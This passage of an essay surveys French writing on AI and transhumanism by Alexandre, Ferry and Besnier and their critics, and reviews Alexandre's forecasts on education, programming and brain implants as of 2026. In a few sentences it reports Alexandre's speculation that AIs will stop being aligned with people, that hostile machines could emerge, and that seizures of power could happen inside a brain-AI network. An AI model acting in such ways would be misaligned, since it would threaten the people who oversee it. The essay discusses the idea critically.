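Alexandre also regards AI as a contest between powers. "They have the GAFA", he writes of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, whereas the French have the CNIL, a data protection authority. In an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, he called Europe a digital colony of the United States and soon of China. Machines learn from data, he explained, and only large consumer platforms collect enough of it. Europe had 28 data authorities and no such platform, so he wanted it to free its data market and reform its schools.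 He was right about the direction, since at the end of 2026 the strongest public models are American and the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese.

His view of a hostile strong AI is less clear. He told Miailhe that whoever controls a "semi-strong" AI, a term he did not define, could paralyse an opponent's economy and army. In the book, according to Picard, he imagines an AI that is conscious of itself and has free will, and recalls that our ancestors eliminated the Neanderthals. He said in the interview that AIs were unlikely to stay aligned with us forever, and that hostile ones might emerge in 20, 200 or 2,000 years. He also thought competition between companies and states made it impossible to stop the research.

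Alexandre mentions neither Bostrom nor Kurzweil in the interview. His worry about alignment is Bostrom's control problem, but he argues for it by comparing species rather than by using Bostrom's reasons. His remedy resembles Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, but he takes it from Elon Musk, who thinks that only a brain that is part machine can survive. Alexandre expected brain-computer interfaces to develop over the next twenty years.

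Alexandre rejects the popular compromise in which machines process the data and humans provide the care. To the economist David Ricardo's 1817 argument that countries gain by specialising in what they do best, he answers that a species that specialises in kindness gives up the means to defend itself, like a country that makes firecrackers in the age of the atomic bomb. This is a fair warning about dependence. But he also expects plots, betrayals and seizures of power inside the network that would join our brains to AIs. If so, a merger would not solve the control problem and would give hostile machines access to people's thoughts.

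### Ferry's two transhumanisms

Ferry's *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016) opens with Chinese geneticists who experimented on 83 human embryos in April 2015. He writes that medicine has tried since antiquity to repair what illness damages. Transhumanists want it to improve healthy people as well, and Ferry shows how easily one aim leads to the other. Cosmetic surgery already treats people who are not ill. Transhumanists also give the example of two men who are 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his parents are short, and ask why a doctor should help only the first if both suffer equally from their height.

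Ferry's best example is a German chip that restores much of the sight of people with retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that gradually blinds about 40,000 people in France. The chip is a medical treatment, but it also joins a person to a machine. The reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin thought the example might reflect Ferry's fears more than any real danger, although Ferry presents the chip as highly desirable.

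Because the line between healing and enhancement is blurred, Ferry instead distinguishes two kinds of transhumanism. Some transhumanists want to improve human beings while keeping them human. Ferry traces this biological form back to the Enlightenment, and above all to Condorcet, who wrote in 1795 that nature had set no limit to our hopes. Others, including Kurzweil, want to create a new posthuman species, if necessary by combining humans with far more intelligent machines. The Singularity belongs to this second project, which Ferry considers a break with humanism.

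The distinction is between two ways of changing humans, so it does not cover Bostrom's control problem. Ferry introduces Bostrom as a leading transhumanist and quotes him on the day when humanity will leave its childhood. Ferry also reproduces the transhumanist manifesto, which Bostrom signed and which makes reducing the risk of human extinction an urgent priority, but a French reader could still easily take Bostrom for a simple enthusiast.

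Ferry rejects both a total ban and complete freedom. He expects a ban to collapse once doctors can remove a disease such as cystic fibrosis from an embryo, because parents will want it for their children. Complete freedom might produce hybrids of human, animal and machine that would horrify most people. He therefore wants states to set limits, but admits that this will be harder than in ordinary bioethics because the techniques advance very fast, few politicians understand them, and enormous companies back them.

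Murilo Vilaça (2022), in *Transumanismo*, agreed that regulation is necessary, including at a global level, but noted that Ferry proposes no specific rules. He also corrected Ferry's description of transhumanism as an American ideology, since it developed largely around Oxford, and his claim that its supporters think healing is obsolete, since they count healing as one kind of enhancement. This makes the revolution Ferry describes look more like an extension of medicine than a replacement for it.

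Ferry called Alexandre's earlier book on longevity, *La mort de la mort*, the best of its kind in French, and both men complained that Europe's leaders did not understand the new technologies. But they disagree about whether people have a choice about enhancement. Alexandre thinks that people must enhance themselves because machines will otherwise outcompete them. Ferry thinks that people may want enhancement for good reasons, such as sparing a child an illness, and that a democracy can accept one technique and refuse another. If competition is as fierce as Alexandre believes, Ferry's limits will not hold. But if no enhanced brain can match the machines, only Ferry's reasons for enhancement remain.

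### Besnier and the other critics

Alexandre had already debated these questions with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier in *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), their joint book on twelve questions about transhumanism. On whether to enhance humans, Alexandre answered that we already do, since "a vaccinated man is already an enhanced man". Guillaume Lejeune (2017), in *Laurent Alexandre et Jean-Michel Besnier. Les robots font-ils l'amour ?*, pointed out that what people do cannot settle what they should do. He added that a vaccine prevents an illness and so does not enhance anyone.

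Besnier thinks that transhumanism comes less from hope than from people's weariness with themselves and fear of being overtaken. He expects widespread hypochondria, with people treating every limit as a disease. He accepts that technology saves lives, but denies that this justifies imposing one idea of happiness on everyone. He also argues that death gives human life part of its meaning, and that without death, love would disappear. He thinks technology has no built-in restraint, so people must restrain it through reflection and political debate.

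The argument about death applies to immortality but has little bearing on competition with machines. The objection about uniformity is more damaging, because Alexandre's own forecast supports it. According to Picard, he expects those who refuse enhancement, whom he calls "the Amish of intelligence", to remain a minority and to become mentally deficient by comparison. He also imagines a minimum welfare payment for cognitive inferiority. If refusing enhancement leaves people that far behind, the choice is barely free. Alexandre replied to Besnier that society needs a counter-power and a democracy less focused on the short term, but Lejeune doubted that any counter-power could stand up to Google. Besnier returned to the subject in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (2023).

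*La guerre des intelligences n'aura pas lieu* (the war of intelligences will not take place), by the neuroscientist Jean-François Lambert and the applied mathematician Rémi Sentis, answers Alexandre in its title. They grant that machines keep getting more powerful, but argue that fantasies of an autonomous AI ignore both how people control what they build and the special nature of human creativity. Their argument addresses the fear of a hostile AI but not the loss of jobs, because a machine under perfect control can still replace a radiologist. The appeal to creativity has also become harder to defend since an AI disproved Erdős's conjecture.

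### The forecasts in 2026

Alexandre thought it absurd to teach every child to code, as it would have been absurd in 1895 to train every child as an electrician. He warned that students on short programming courses would graduate just as AI automated basic programming. He was largely right about AI's ability to program, as METR's results on long software tasks confirm. Those results do not measure job losses among programmers, however, and radiologists, whom he expected to disappear within a few years, are still at work.

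His alternative to teaching children to code has aged badly. He thought a child of ordinary ability would do a thousand times better to learn to read, summarise and criticise a text, because critical thinking would protect them from AI. Chatbots now summarise texts in seconds. Critical thinking is still worth teaching, but it is no longer safe to assume that only people will do this work.

Something close to Alexandre's forecast for schooling exists on a small scale. *L'Alpha School à la conquête des États-Unis* describes Alpha School, a private school in Austin, Texas, where AI directs the learning and adults act as guides. The school has spread to Miami and Brownsville and plans to open in more than a dozen other American cities. It resembles Alexandre's combination of a digital platform and an inspiring adult, but falls far short of the transformation of public education that he expected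 to begin in 2020. The expansion is also evidence only of demand for such schools. Determining whether the pupils learn more would require the kind of randomised trial that Alexandre recommends.

Alexandre's date for neuro-enhancement, 2035, is still years away. Musk's company Neuralink first put an implant in a person in January 2024. The patient was a paralysed man who used it to control a computer, which in Ferry's terms was healing rather than enhancement.

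Alexandre's 2023 edition of *La guerre des intelligences* has a new subtitle, "à l'heure de ChatGPT" (in the age of ChatGPT), and 473 pages instead of 339. Its summary begins with the 200 million users ChatGPT gained in a few weeks. Reflecting the change of emphasis, a French defence ministry library catalogue files the first edition under education and the new one under artificial intelligence. Agence Europe's reviewer found the book well worth reading but full of Alexandre's personal beliefs, and noted that its scenarios bring out the dangers of AI despite his optimism.

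Ferry has also turned from medicine to machines, with the 2025 book *IA : grand remplacement ou complémentarité ?* (AI: great replacement or complementarity?). Alexandre has gone further in his attack on education. In 2017 he wanted the state to rebuild the schools, but in *Ne faites plus d'études* (stop studying), he and Olivier Babeau now recommend teaching oneself, taking very short courses and learning to direct AIs. Alexandre told Nicolas de Pape, in *Laurent Alexandre*, that universities are sending young people to the slaughter, and that if he were 18 he would start a company at once. He also complained that universities had admitted students who were not intelligent or brave enough, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier attack on elites who guard their monopoly on intelligence.
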